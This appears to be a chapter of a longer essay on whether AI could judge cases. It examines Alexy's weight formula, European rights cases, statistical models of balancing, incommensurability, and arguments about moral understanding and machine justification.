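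Disclosure takes much less effort. UNESCO's guidelines call on courts to tell people when and how they use AI, and Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted a policy requiring disclosure when AI tools influence proceedings, as Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* reports. Disclosure is more useful before the decision than at the end of a final judgment, where it does little for the loser except give her a suspicion she cannot confirm. Ehrlich imagines a court that gives the parties the machine's draft and asks their lawyers what is wrong with it. The side that would lose under the draft has a far stronger motive to find mistakes than a tired judge does, and the judge has to listen to both sides before she rules. This works well when both sides have lawyers, but a tenant without one may not recognize a misreading of the statute in the draft.

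Kralik, who spent 16 years as a judge in Los Angeles, makes the most demanding proposal in *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026). Judges could use AI as a tool, but they would have to read the key pleadings and evidence, assess the law and the witnesses' credibility, and write the essential parts of their decisions themselves. Writing is a good safeguard because it is hard to write out a reason one does not have. A judge who starts explaining why a tenant is lying may discover halfway through that she doesn't think so. The requirement also removes the incentive to accept an AI draft just to avoid writing, since she has to write the central paragraph whichever side wins.

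The rule would be hard to enforce, because a judge could ask the machine for the essential paragraph too, and after *Morgan* nobody could easily question her about it. It would also use up much of the time the machine saved. But the essential part of a judgment is often short. The machine could set out the history of the tenancy, the text of the statute and the calculation of interest, and the judge would check them. She would then have to write perhaps five sentences on why this stain was damage and not wear, which should take her about ten minutes if she has looked at the photographs.

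## How courts balance values and whether a formula can do it

When a newspaper's right to publish conflicts with a suspect's right to his reputation, there may be no rule about which comes first, so the court has to weigh them. Deciding whether a carpet stain is damage or wear also takes judgment, but there the judge applies one rule to one set of facts. The balancing argument against automating judicial decisions rests on cases like the newspaper's. If a formula could do the weighing, a machine could run it, and the argument would be much weaker. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has published the best-known formula of this kind.

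### Applying a rule

In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) uses German murder law to show what applying a rule involves. Under that law, murder carries a life sentence, and killing someone treacherously is murder. A killer acts treacherously by exploiting the fact that the victim is unsuspecting and defenceless, as someone who kills a sleeping person does. The defendant killed a sleeping person, so he goes to prison for life. A court may have to argue for any of these premises, but once it accepts them, the sentence follows logically.

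Courts can resolve many conflicts between legal rules by applying further rules. A constitution overrides a statute, a later statute overrides an earlier one, and a specific provision overrides a general one.

In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (2003), Alexy describes a case that German judges could have decided by rules but didn't. A man called Lüth urged cinemas and the public to boycott the new film by Veit Harlan, who had made the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. A Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop because it thought the boycott violated the civil code's section on conduct contrary to public policy. The constitution protects free expression but lets general laws limit it, and the civil code is a general law, so Lüth would have lost on a strict reading of the rules.

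In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for him. It thought the Hamburg court should have weighed free expression against the interests the code protected, because checking each rule separately was not enough. German courts have balanced rights this way ever since, including in disputes between private people.

### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries now do their balancing at the end of a longer procedure called the proportionality test. Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, give an example from Poland. In 2016 the regional parliament banned coal and wood heating in Kraków because of the city's catastrophic smog. Opponents of the ban complained that it violated property rights and discriminated against people with coal heating. A court applying the full test to such a ban would ask four questions:

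1. Legitimate aim: is the purpose one that the state may pursue? Protecting people's health is. Ruining coal merchants who support the opposition would not be.
2. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve the purpose? If all the smog came from traffic, the ban would burden homeowners for nothing.
3. Necessity: would a milder measure work equally well? The city might have required filters or better fuel.
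4. Balancing: is the gain important enough to justify the harm to the people who lose by it?

The measure has to pass all four. The Polish courts upheld the ban.

Alexy starts with suitability and points out that neither suitability nor necessity requires anyone to rank values. If a ban does nothing for the air, dropping it helps homeowners and harms nobody. The same is true of replacing it with an equally effective rule about filters. With good data on smoke and lung health, a machine could in principle judge whether a ban is suitable and necessary as well as a judge could.

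But a milder measure is often a little less effective. If filters removed most of the smoke and a ban removed nearly all of it, the ban would pass the necessity test, and the court would have to decide whether the extra clean air justified the burden on homeowners. Alexy adds that the milder measure may harm some third interest, for example if the city paid for the filters with money meant for hospitals. Hard cases therefore tend to reach the fourth question.

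### Alexy's weight formula

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that there are no rational standards for this last step, so that judges weigh rights either arbitrarily or out of unreflective habit. Alexy replied that balancing has a structure, much as applying a rule does. The more a measure harms one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. His weight formula expresses this as a ratio:

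Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The letter i marks the right that the measure restricts, and j marks the right or public goal on the other side. The symbols mean the following:

- Iᵢ is how seriously the measure interferes with the restricted right.
- Iⱼ is how seriously the competing right or goal would suffer without the measure.
- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are abstract weights, meaning how important each side is apart from the particular case. The right to life, for instance, has more abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
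- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are.
- Wᵢ,ⱼ is the result, the weight of the restricted right relative to its competitor in this case.

Interference and abstract weight each score 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability scores 1 if the assumptions are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the restricted right prevails and the measure is unconstitutional. If it is below 1, the measure stands. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which Alexy treats as a matter of discretion. When the abstract weights are equal, as they often are, they cancel out.

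German tobacco companies, for example, challenged a duty to print health warnings on their products. The Constitutional Court considered the duty a light interference with their freedom to do business and considered the health risks of smoking very serious. The formula gives 1/4, so the companies lose easily. A total ban on tobacco would score 4/4, which makes the outcome much less clear.

Alexy doubles the score at each step, instead of using 1, 2 and 3, because he thinks doubling fits the way a right resists more and more strongly as the interference with it grows. He also offers a finer scale with nine steps, running from 1 to 256. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street would be a very serious interference for a trivial reason, so the restricted right gets a weight of 256. If the steps ran from 1 to 9 and the court subtracted one score from the other, the result would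 be only 8. Alexy stops at nine steps because a judge has to be able to justify each score, and nobody could explain what makes an interference "seriously slightly moderate".

### The *Titanic* case

Alexy's main example is a dispute between free speech and personal honour. *Titanic*, a German satirical magazine, called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". An appeal court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks, and the magazine complained to the Constitutional Court.

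The judges considered the award a serious interference with free expression, because damages might make the staff less willing to produce the magazine as they had before. "Born Murderer" was part of a running joke in which the magazine gave people invented birth names, such as "born Citizen" for the federal president, Richard von Weizsäcker. In that context the judges saw no serious attack on the officer, and Alexy classes the harm as moderate or perhaps light. But they considered "Cripple" humiliating and disrespectful to a severely disabled man, and therefore a serious violation of his rights.

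Alexy rates the case in words, but his scale gives a number for each rating. Free expression is the restricted right. The abstract weights are equal, so they cancel out, and so does reliability, because nobody disputed the facts.

| Insult | Harm to free speech from the award | Harm to the officer without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born Murderer" | serious (4) | moderate (2) or light (1) | 4/2 = 2, or 4/1 = 4 |
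| "cripple" | serious (4) | serious (4) | 4/4 = 1 |

The magazine therefore wins on "born Murderer". On "cripple", the formula produces a stalemate, and the award stood. Alexy explains that a restriction is disproportionate only if it does more serious harm than it prevents, so it survives a stalemate.

The arithmetic is trivial, and the hard part is choosing the scores. Alexy admits that people can dispute whether "born Murderer" was only a moderate insult. A soldier might well find it worse than "cripple". If the judges had called it serious, the result would have been 1 instead of 2, and the magazine would have lost on both counts. The result also depends on the scale. Alexy thinks "cripple" was an extraordinarily serious violation because it attacked the officer's dignity. On his nine-step scale, that would score 256. If the award were a middling serious interference, scored at 128, the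 stalemate would become a clear win for the officer.

### Speech against reputation in Strasbourg

Other courts balance without a formula. In *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights used a list of criteria. The newspaper *Bild* had named a television actor in reporting his arrest for possessing cocaine at the Munich beer festival, and it later reported his confession and fine. German courts banned further publication of most of this, partly because they considered the offence too minor to justify exposing him. The publisher complained that the bans violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

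Reputation falls under Article 8, on private life, but only if the attack is serious enough. Mansoori (2012), in *Case Law, Axel Springer v Germany*, adds that people cannot rely on Article 8 when they lose their reputation as a foreseeable result of their own actions, such as committing a crime. The Court then went through six criteria:

| Criterion | The Court's finding |
|---|---|
| Contribution to a debate of general interest | The arrest and conviction were public facts about the justice system, of some general interest |
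| How well known the person is, and the subject of the report | The actor played a police superintendent in a popular series and was a public figure |
| The person's earlier conduct | He had told interviewers about his private life, so he could expect less privacy |
| How the paper got the information, and whether it was true | Prosecutors had confirmed it, and nobody disputed it |
| Content, form and consequences of the report | The articles reported facts without insults or baseless claims |
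| Severity of the sanction | The penalties were mild but could still discourage reporting |

The Court found by 12 votes to 5 that Germany had violated the publisher's freedom of expression. The majority's findings on every criterion favoured the newspaper to some degree, so the judges did not have to decide how much fame justifies how much intrusion. A true report about an unknown nurse's drug habit would be harder to judge, because some criteria would favour publication and others privacy. The Court gives the criteria no weights, although 5RB's *Axel Springer AG v Germany* notes that it calls the contribution to public debate the "initial and essential" criterion.

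The dissenting judges, whose opinion appears on Lexploria, used much the same criteria. They objected mainly that the German courts had already done the balancing properly and that the Strasbourg court should not redo it. The majority agreed in principle that its job was to review national courts, not replace them. A machine that scored all six criteria perfectly would still need a way to determine how far to defer to a court that had scored them differently.

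### Safety against privacy

*S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008) shows the factual side of balancing more clearly. English police arrested S., an 11-year-old boy, for attempted robbery, and Michael Marper for harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper after the couple reconciled. The police had taken fingerprints and DNA samples from both and refused to destroy them. English law let the police keep such material indefinitely from anyone suspected of almost any offence, regardless of age and even without a conviction.

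The aim was legitimate, and keeping DNA helps to solve crimes. The British government reported that more than 8,000 profiles that the police would once have had to destroy had later matched crime scenes. These matches involved about 13,000 offences, including 109 murders. But the European Court of Human Rights observed that the figures did not show how many of these matches had led to convictions, or how many depended on keeping everyone's DNA for ever. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted adults only if they faced charges for violent or sexual crimes, and normally for three years. The Court also thought that treating innocent people like convicts stigmatised them and was especially harmful to children. All 17 judges found that the "blanket and indiscriminate" policy violated the right to private life.

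Scotland's system was milder but probably also a little less effective, so the necessity test could not settle the matter. Neither court used Alexy's formula, but it helps show where they disagreed. We can treat the abstract weights as equal, the interference with privacy as certain and the danger to the public as serious (4). If keeping the DNA is a moderate interference (2), the result depends on how reliable the evidence for the policy is. Reliable evidence gives 2/4, and the government wins. Plausible evidence gives 2/2, a tie. Evidence that is merely not evidently false gives 2/1, and privacy outweighs the policy.

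In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had ruled for the police in the same case. Most of its judges doubted that keeping the samples interfered with private life, and considered any interference very modest. If the interference is scored as light, with a 1, the government wins or draws at every level of evidence. The formula is useful for showing exactly where the House of Lords and the Strasbourg court disagreed, but it can't show which court was right about what it means to a child to have his DNA in a police database.

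### Where the scores come from

Alexy does not claim that his formula can produce the scores. He writes that its real premises are judgments, not numbers, so it resembles logic, which connects the premises of a murder case without proving them. He answers Habermas that judges give reasons for their scores and that other people can criticise those reasons. In *Titanic*, the court explained why damages might deter satirists and why "cripple" was humiliating. This is a good reply to the charge that balancing is arbitrary, but it also means that automating the formula leaves the harder work of choosing and justifying the scores still to be done.

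Alexy also runs the formula backwards, inferring a score from a court's decision. The Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis although it considered the evidence for the ban only plausible. If the danger to public health was serious, it scores 4, and a reliability of ½ reduces that to 2. Since the court upheld the ban, the interference with liberty cannot have scored more than 2, so the court must have considered it moderate at most. This is a sensible way to check whether a court is consistent from one case to the next, but a score inferred from the result can't have helped the court reach it.

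A further problem with the numbers is that light, moderate and serious are only ranks, which give the order of the steps but not the distance between them. When a court compares just two interferences, any rising series of numbers favours the same side. But once the formula multiplies interference by abstract weight, the choice of numbers can change the outcome. Suppose one side has a serious interference and a light abstract weight, while both scores on the other side are moderate. If the three ranks are scored 1, 2 and 4, the result is 4/4, a stalemate. With 1, 2 and 3 it is 3/4 and the first side loses, and with 1, 3 and 10 it is 10/9 and the first side wins. Choosing 1, 2 and 4 amounts to deciding that one step of interference is worth exactly one step of abstract weight, and no constitution contains that rule. Alexy can reply that he offers the numbers only as an illustration, which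 protects his theory, but a machine would have to calculate with them.

### Mathematical models of balancing

Zufall, Kimura and Peng (2022) tried to supply the missing scores in *Towards a simple mathematical model for the legal concept of balancing of interests*, which models conflicts between privacy and access to information under European Union law. In a typical case, a man wants a search engine to remove old articles about him. The model has three inputs. The first is the person's status, scored from 0 to 1, with 0.25 for an ordinary university employee, 0.5 for the mayor of Paris and 0.95 for the US president. The second is the sphere of the information, also scored from 0 to 1, with 0.05 for health data, 0.75 for professional misconduct and 0.95 for a major crime. The third is the number of years since the events.

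The output, u, is also between 0 and 1, and a high value favours access. A German lawyer qualified to be a judge chose a value of u for every combination of five levels of status, five spheres and six points in time, which makes 150 in all. For instance, the US president's current health data scored 0.40. A major crime by a university employee scored 0.65 when it had just happened and 0.35 after ten years. The researchers then fitted a curve to these points by least squares, the standard method for making a curve's errors as small as possible. If p is status, s is the sphere and t is the number of years, the fitted model is roughly:

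u = (−0.01p + 0.53s + 0.24p² + 0.30ps − 0.06s²) / (0.17L² − 0.21L + 1), where L = ln(t + 1)

The term 0.30ps gives public information more weight when it concerns a prominent person. The bottom line of the formula reduces the public's interest as time passes. D'Amato's 1977 regression would have been fitted to decided cases, whereas this one was fitted to a single lawyer's estimates about hypothetical cases.

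Zufall and colleagues tested the model on a real dispute. The managing director of a large German regional association had called in sick shortly before it reported a deficit of nearly one million euros. He later asked for the removal of search results about this, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected his claim in 2020. The researchers gave him a status score of 0.6 and the information a sphere score of 0.82, and counted six years. The model produced 0.5126, just above their threshold of 0.5, matching the court's decision.

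The margin is too small to mean much. When the researchers left out each of the 150 points in turn and predicted it from the others, the average error was 0.073, almost six times the result's distance from the threshold. With a status of 0.55 instead of 0.6, the result falls to 0.49 and the director wins. He also wins if the count starts in 2011, the year of the deficit, instead of 2012, because the seventh year also lowers the result to about 0.49. Even D'Amato's machine would have sent a case this close to a human court.

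The formula also gives some odd results. It makes the public's interest about 7% stronger after one year than on the day of the event, although the lawyer's scores fall with time. Because the researchers assumed that every fact eventually becomes private, even the most public fact about the most famous person on earth would fall below the threshold after about 23 years, far beyond the ten years covered by the data. A better curve could remove both faults, but historians would still object to the assumption.

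Even with more data, someone would have to decide in advance that three criteria are enough, that each can be expressed as a number, what the right answer is in 150 cases, and where the threshold lies. The researchers accept that another lawyer might have chosen different values and that real cases can require new criteria, and they recommend procedural safeguards for any practical use. Their main claim is that such a model treats like cases alike and lets everyone see how, which is an advantage over a judge whose weighing nobody can inspect. But Alexy had denied that legal interests fit a continuous scale from 0 to 1, since judges often struggle to tell a light interference from a serious one.

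The model by Araszkiewicz and colleagues is newer and handles more than two values. Each value has a minimum that any decision must meet, and the model ranks highest the decision that exceeds the minimums by the most, with a bonus for spreading the benefit evenly. In their version of the Kraków case, the minimum for private property is 0.6, and they assume that the ban on stoves would satisfy that value to a level of 0.7. The ban meets every minimum and ranks above a rule requiring filters because it does much more for health and the environment. If the minimum for property were 0.75, the ban would be unlawful regardless of how many lives it saved. The researchers acknowledge that lawyers do not use such numbers, and they propose to reconstruct them from past judgments or obtain them from expert lawyers.

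In both models, the balancing happens before the calculation starts. A large language model could do this step without a lawyer, since it can read a case file, call an interference "serious" and explain why. Whether it can do so properly without understanding what is at stake is a separate question.

### Lines and rocks

All of this assumes that values can be scored. Sceptics argue that values such as privacy and safety are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court gave the most quoted version of this view in *Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco* (1988), a case about an Ohio law that put companies from other states at a disadvantage in lawsuits. His colleagues weighed the law's burden on trade between states against Ohio's interests and struck it down. Scalia wrote that this was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular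 rock is heavy". He also voted to strike the law down, but because it discriminated against out-of-state companies, which he could establish without weighing anything.

In *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), the Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis argued that the language of weights makes a moral question look like a neutral measurement, so judges stop making the moral arguments that the case requires. He also argued that it lets them count interests that should not count. In 1994, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a film that mocked God, Jesus and Mary, after weighing the film-makers' freedom against the religious feelings of Tyrol's mostly Catholic population. For Tsakyrakis, the question is whether people have any right to stop others from watching a film that offends them, because if they don't, it doesn't matter how many of them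 are offended or how deeply.

Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, two German defenders of Alexy, replied in 2012 that balancing does not replace moral argument. The formula shows which judgments a court must justify, and the court justifies them with moral argument. They seem right about the formula, but Tsakyrakis also objects to how judges use it. A court that writes "serious" next to one interest and "moderate" next to another may not have argued for either rating. Tsakyrakis's point about offended Catholics is perhaps easier to answer, because a court could refuse to treat preventing offence as a legitimate aim and never reach the balancing stage.

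Klatt and Meister, like Alexy, argue that judges compare values indirectly, by asking how important each is from the point of view of the constitution. This gives judges a common standard, so they don't have to ask whether an insult is bigger than 12,000 marks. Scalia's example becomes less absurd if one adds a purpose, since a builder who knows what he is building can sensibly say that the length of a beam matters more than the weight of a rock. This is harder for judges, because lawyers disagree far more about the purpose of a constitution than builders do about the purpose of a wall.

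The American philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes two ideas that Scalia's remark conflates. Two things are incommensurable if no single unit measures both. They are incomparable only if neither is better, they aren't equal, and no other comparison holds between them. The lack of a common unit does not prove that two things can't be compared. In Alexy's cigar stub example, everybody can see that a clean pavement matters less than a lifetime in prison without a unit that measures both cleanliness and freedom. Chang then imagines improving the worse option in small steps. It would be strange if one tiny improvement made the two options incomparable, so she concludes that options closer in value are probably comparable too.

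For those closer cases she proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". If two things are exactly equal, a slight improvement to one must make it the better of the two. Suppose the insult "cripple" and the award of 12,000 marks were exactly equal in seriousness. Cutting the award to 11,900 marks would then settle the case for the officer, because the burden on the magazine would be smaller. Hardly anyone would think such a small cut could decide the case. The insult and the award may instead be on a par, meaning that they can be compared, but not that precisely. Alexy's formula gives a score of 1 both to things that are equal and to things that are on a par, and his crude scale hides the difference because it rates 11,900 marks and 12,000 marks as equally "serious".

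On Chang's account, most balancing is possible in principle, but the account does not make it computable because it provides no procedure for finding out which relation holds. Some philosophers reject parity and think that supposed cases of it are merely vague.

### What incommensurability means for human judges

If two values, such as privacy and safety, can't be compared, a human judge can't compare them either, however experienced she is. She can say that privacy weighs more, but on the sceptic's view she has simply chosen it. Incommensurability is therefore an objection to balancing by anyone, and a poor reason for preferring human judges to machines.

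Court decisions suggest that the problem arises in some cases but not all. Seventeen judges from seventeen countries agreed in *S. and Marper*, which would be surprising if they had been choosing at random, though judges on the same court share habits and precedents. In *Axel Springer* the Court split, and it reached the opposite result from the German courts. Some comparisons are probably easy and others very hard, as Chang's account implies.

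A legal system could give up balancing. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, an article in the German Law Journal, makes the fair point that the critique of balancing matters in practice only if there are convincing alternatives. One alternative is to end the proportionality test after the necessity stage. Another, which English courts developed, is to overturn a decision only if no reasonable authority could have made it. A third is to define categories, for example by making true reports of criminal trials always lawful and false accusations always unlawful.

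Categories would make machines more suitable as judges, because applying a category is closer to Alexy's murder example than to *Titanic*. Anyone persuaded by Scalia should therefore be less persuaded by the balancing argument, whose first premise is that courts must balance in some cases. But whoever writes the category still has to weigh the values, deciding once for thousands of future cases how much reputation to give up for free speech. The category will sometimes produce a result that nobody would have chosen for the particular person in court.

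Some cases are painful under any method of deciding them. *Tragic Cases* (Toledo, 2021) discusses the philosopher Manuel Atienza's idea of a case in which every possible decision sacrifices something essential to a fundamental value. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could separate the conjoined twins Jodie and Mary, as they were called in court. Both would die within months without the operation, which would probably save Jodie but would certainly kill Mary at once. The parents objected to the operation, and the judges allowed it. Human life was the value on both sides, so the options shared a common unit, and a machine could have compared the expected numbers of survivors. The judges wrote at great length, and gave different reasons, because they had to justify killing one child to save the other.

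When the reasons on each side are on a par, or run out altogether, somebody still has to decide. Chang thinks that people facing such choices in their own lives can give themselves a new reason for one option by committing to it. But a judge is choosing for other people, and Sparks and Jayaram would say that litigants are most subject to her will in these cases. Tasioulas could answer that these are also the cases in which litigants have most reason to want a person who will answer for the choice. On either view, neither a better formula nor a better judge can remove the question of who may choose in a true stalemate and who must answer for the choice.

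## Whether balancing values requires understanding them

According to the balancing argument, a large language model should not decide cases like *Titanic*, even if it can score each interference and defend the scores, because proper balancing requires moral understanding, which machines lack. People disagreed about this from the start. In *Rhetorical Machines for Human Rights-Based Adjudication*, Gradoni retells a story from Weizenbaum's 1976 book in which McCarthy asks what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer and answers, "Nothing". Gradoni thinks that answer was false then and still is.

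### What moral understanding is

Suppose a local newspaper truthfully reports that a nurse was fined for possessing cocaine. Few people have heard of her, and no patient was harmed. She asks a court to order the paper to remove her name from the online article. The judge weighs her privacy against the paper's freedom to report on the courts and rules for the nurse.

The philosopher Alison Hills set out an influential account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her view, someone can know that an act is wrong, and even know the reason, without understanding why it is wrong. Understanding also takes a grasp of how the reason supports the conclusion, which she spells out as six abilities. A judge who understands why the nurse should win can:

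1. follow another person's explanation of why she should win;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. reach the conclusion from the reasons;
4. reach the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are a little different, for example if the nurse had stolen the drug from her ward;
5. give the right reasons when told the conclusion;
6. give the right reasons for the conclusion in the similar case.

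Hills also requires the conclusion to be true and the reasons to be the ones that make it true. Her main example is a woman who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat, asks a reliable friend and simply believes the answer. The woman may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she could not defend the view or work out whether it applies to eggs.

A judge can therefore reach the right answer without understanding it. For example, a judge who secretly phoned a wise colleague before every ruling could have a perfect record without understanding why any of the rulings were right. Empathy, the capacity to sense or share what others feel, is also different from understanding. It may help a judge notice how frightened the nurse is of losing her job, but it can also mislead the judge, because the nurse is crying in the courtroom and the patients who might want to know about the conviction are not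 there.

Hills's list does not include consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. Her six abilities are things a person can do with reasons, whatever it feels like to do them, so a machine could perhaps have all six without feeling anything. Some people will find this hard to accept because they doubt that anyone who could never be humiliated could grasp what is bad about humiliation.

### Why a court might want it

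A judge who understands the reasons behind a ruling is more likely to decide the next, slightly different case correctly, and she can justify the ruling to the newspaper's lawyers when they object. Hills adds that someone who does the right thing for the reasons that make it right deserves a kind of credit that a lucky or merely obedient person does not.

A hypothetical machine writes balancing opinions that experts cannot tell from a good judge's, in both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and answers follow-up questions as well as the judge would. It offers both practical benefits, since it gets new cases right and can justify its rulings. Any remaining objection must be to how it reaches its rulings or to what it is.

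### Context and changing norms

Crootof doubts machines partly because legal rules leave so much unstated. She describes an experiment in which groups of programmers wrote software to enforce New York speed limits. For the same driving, software written to follow the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, while software written to follow the law's intent issued 1.5. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether to ignore small infractions and whether several violations in quick succession counted as one. Results varied widely even within the "letter" group, with a standard deviation of 453 tickets.

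A speed limit leaves this much open, and a phrase such as "reasonable expectation of privacy" leaves far more. The programmers had to settle every question in advance, but someone can simply tell a language model to apply the limit sensibly, and it can excuse a driver who briefly went two miles an hour too fast while overtaking a tractor. Crootof limits her claim to AI "absent a breakthrough in machine intelligence", so she did not mean it to cover all possible machines.

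Her point that judges absorb changing social norms is harder to dismiss, and she adds that their reasoning also strengthens those norms. The imagined machine writes like a good judge of today, but it will match a good judge in ten years only if somebody updates it. Its developers could retrain it on recent judgments, but if machines wrote those judgments, it would be learning from its own output. It would then have to learn about changing attitudes from legislation, newspapers and ordinary conversation. Human judges do much the same, but they also learn by taking part in social life, such as raising children and arguing with their neighbours.

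Living among the people one judges can also be a handicap. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a 15-year-old sentenced by a court on the Isle of Man to three strokes of the birch. The island's authorities argued that local opinion supported birching. Judges from across Europe nevertheless found the punishment degrading by the standards of the day. The only dissenter was the British judge, Gerald Fitzmaurice, who admitted that his view might be influenced by his own upbringing, at a time when schools routinely beat boys. He knew the local norms from experience, but most people would now say he got the case wrong.

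### Following a rule and acting in accordance with it

In *Chief Justice John Roberts Is a Robot* (2014), the Canadian law professors Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen consider what would follow if a respected judge turned out to be a machine. They rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with it. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, but continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers all fitted the rule, but he had not been following it as we do.

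Kerr and Mathen argue that a machine could produce the correct legal outcome every time and still only act in accordance with the law, because it has no commitment to the rules and has not shared the customs and history that give them their point. They apply this to any machine outside our way of life, but not to one that had somehow grown up as a member of a community.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that colonial judges decided cases in communities they did not belong to, so membership cannot be a condition of being able to judge. Colonial courts are weak evidence that outsiders can judge well, but *Tyrer* is stronger evidence. Relying on Wittgenstein also creates a difficulty for Kerr and Mathen. He explained rule-following through training, correction and agreement about how to go on, and denied that anything hidden in a pupil's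 head settles which rule the pupil is following. The imagined machine accepts correction, cites last year's rulings and points out when a lawyer has misread one, which is a large part of the practice of following legal rules. It still has no life that those rules could damage, for example through a newspaper printing its conviction. This is a reason to doubt that it belongs to our community, but it is less clear why it would prevent the machine from understanding privacy.

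Critics can also point out that judging involves more than balancing values. The judge in the nurse's case has to decide whether to believe the nurse's account of the harm she has suffered. The judge also has to interpret the privacy statute using its wording, history and purpose, and choose between these when they conflict. The law gives that choice to her, and she should not simply copy what most of her colleagues did. A machine built to reproduce past rulings would copy them, treating unexplained differences between judges as errors to average out.

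This is a fair criticism of D'Amato's regression, but it applies less to a language model, which can set out the competing interpretations and argue for the unpopular one. A critic might reply that the model still has no inner sense of justice to guide its choice, but no court tests prospective judges for that either. Such objections may hold for today's systems, and a critic may expect them to keep holding, but each depends on machines lacking an ability that a later one might have.

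### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi wants an argument that no progress in AI could defeat, so he grants that the machine's judgments are perfect. He borrows a character from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a Martian that knows so much physics that it can predict human behaviour from the movements of particles. He adds a "syntax monster", which predicts new texts from statistical patterns in old ones. In their imaginary universes, each can predict every human judgment word for word, and people decide to let it take over the courts.

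Suppose the Martian and the monster each rule that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian could only answer that, given the arrangement of particles, a human judge's printer would have produced the same ruling. The monster could only cite the frequency of certain patterns of letters. Tom wanted to know what justified making him pay. Both answers describe causes and correlations, so neither is even a bad justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle and keep his money. The monster could still forecast markets perfectly well as an economist, because those forecasts rest on causes and correlations.

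He argues that any AI that works from data is in the same position as the monster, because both reach their results through correlations. The argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious, and he is even willing to assume that the monster understands the meaning of every word it writes. Nor does the argument idealise human judges. A judge who says "there is a rule, so I applied it" has given the right sort of reason, and so has a tyrant who acts on a whim, though the tyrant's reason is terrible. A traffic light also passes his test, because the law makes the demand to stop and the light is only part of that demand, but software that generates payment orders for a judge to paste into a judgment does not.

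The argument depends heavily on the assumption that an AI judge only predicts what people would consider correct. Ebrahimi Afrouzi illustrates this with software that moderates social media by predicting which posts a human moderator would flag as hate speech. That description fits many systems well, and it fits the first stage of training a language model. But developers then train the model further by rewarding good answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so the model learns to produce correct answers and not just likely ones. A model that finds a new proof is not predicting what a mathematician would write. Legal answers can't be checked this way, and the rewards for them depend mostly on human opinion, so his description fits them better than it fits mathematical answers.

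Ebrahimi Afrouzi also considers the objection that human judges decide by means of brain cells, which have no understanding of justice. He replies that this confuses two levels of description. Brain cells correspond to a computer's circuits, while a judge's reasoning takes place at a higher level and cannot be reduced to what the cells do. The reply is sensible, but a defender of machines can use it too. "Correlations between patterns of text" may be an accurate low-level description of a system that, at a higher level, applies a rule about privacy. Ebrahimi Afrouzi denies that machines have such a higher level, and he likens talk of artificial judges that have real normative reasons to talk of magical creatures. But researchers can examine a model's internal workings to try to find out whether it has one.

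### Stated reasons and real reasons

Volokh would still consider the imagined machine a good judge, because he evaluates a machine by its opinions and not by how it produces them. Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, reasons similarly in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019). He thinks critics wrongly assume that a machine can match human experts only by working as they do.

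But Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out that Volokh deliberately asks the machine for reasons that support its decision, not for an explanation of why it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that such reasons may have had nothing to do with the result. A passer-by could write an equally good defence of the ruling against Tom without changing how the monster reached it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that how a ruling was reached matters even if the ruling can be justified, because in many cases several results could be justified, or none fully. The result's authority then comes partly from the procedure that produced it, and people have grounds to accept a procedure that decides on the basis of reasons. This argument applies to balancing, where a competent judge could often have ruled either way. It helps less in the closest cases, because if the nurse's privacy and the newspaper's freedom really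 are on a par, in Chang's sense, then reasons did not settle the matter for the human judge either.

The rejoinder also works better against the monster than against Volokh's own design, in which the machine compares its drafts for each result before it decides. In that design the reasons affect the outcome, because the newspaper would have won if the argument for the nurse had been less persuasive.

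Human judges may do something similar. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he would think over the evidence, wait for a hunch and then look for legal reasoning to support it. In 2012 the psychologist Lars Hall and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about moral issues and used a trick page to reverse some of their answers. When the researchers asked them to explain the reversed answers, many argued for the opposite of what they had ticked minutes earlier. They were sincere, and they seem to have found their reasons as they went along.

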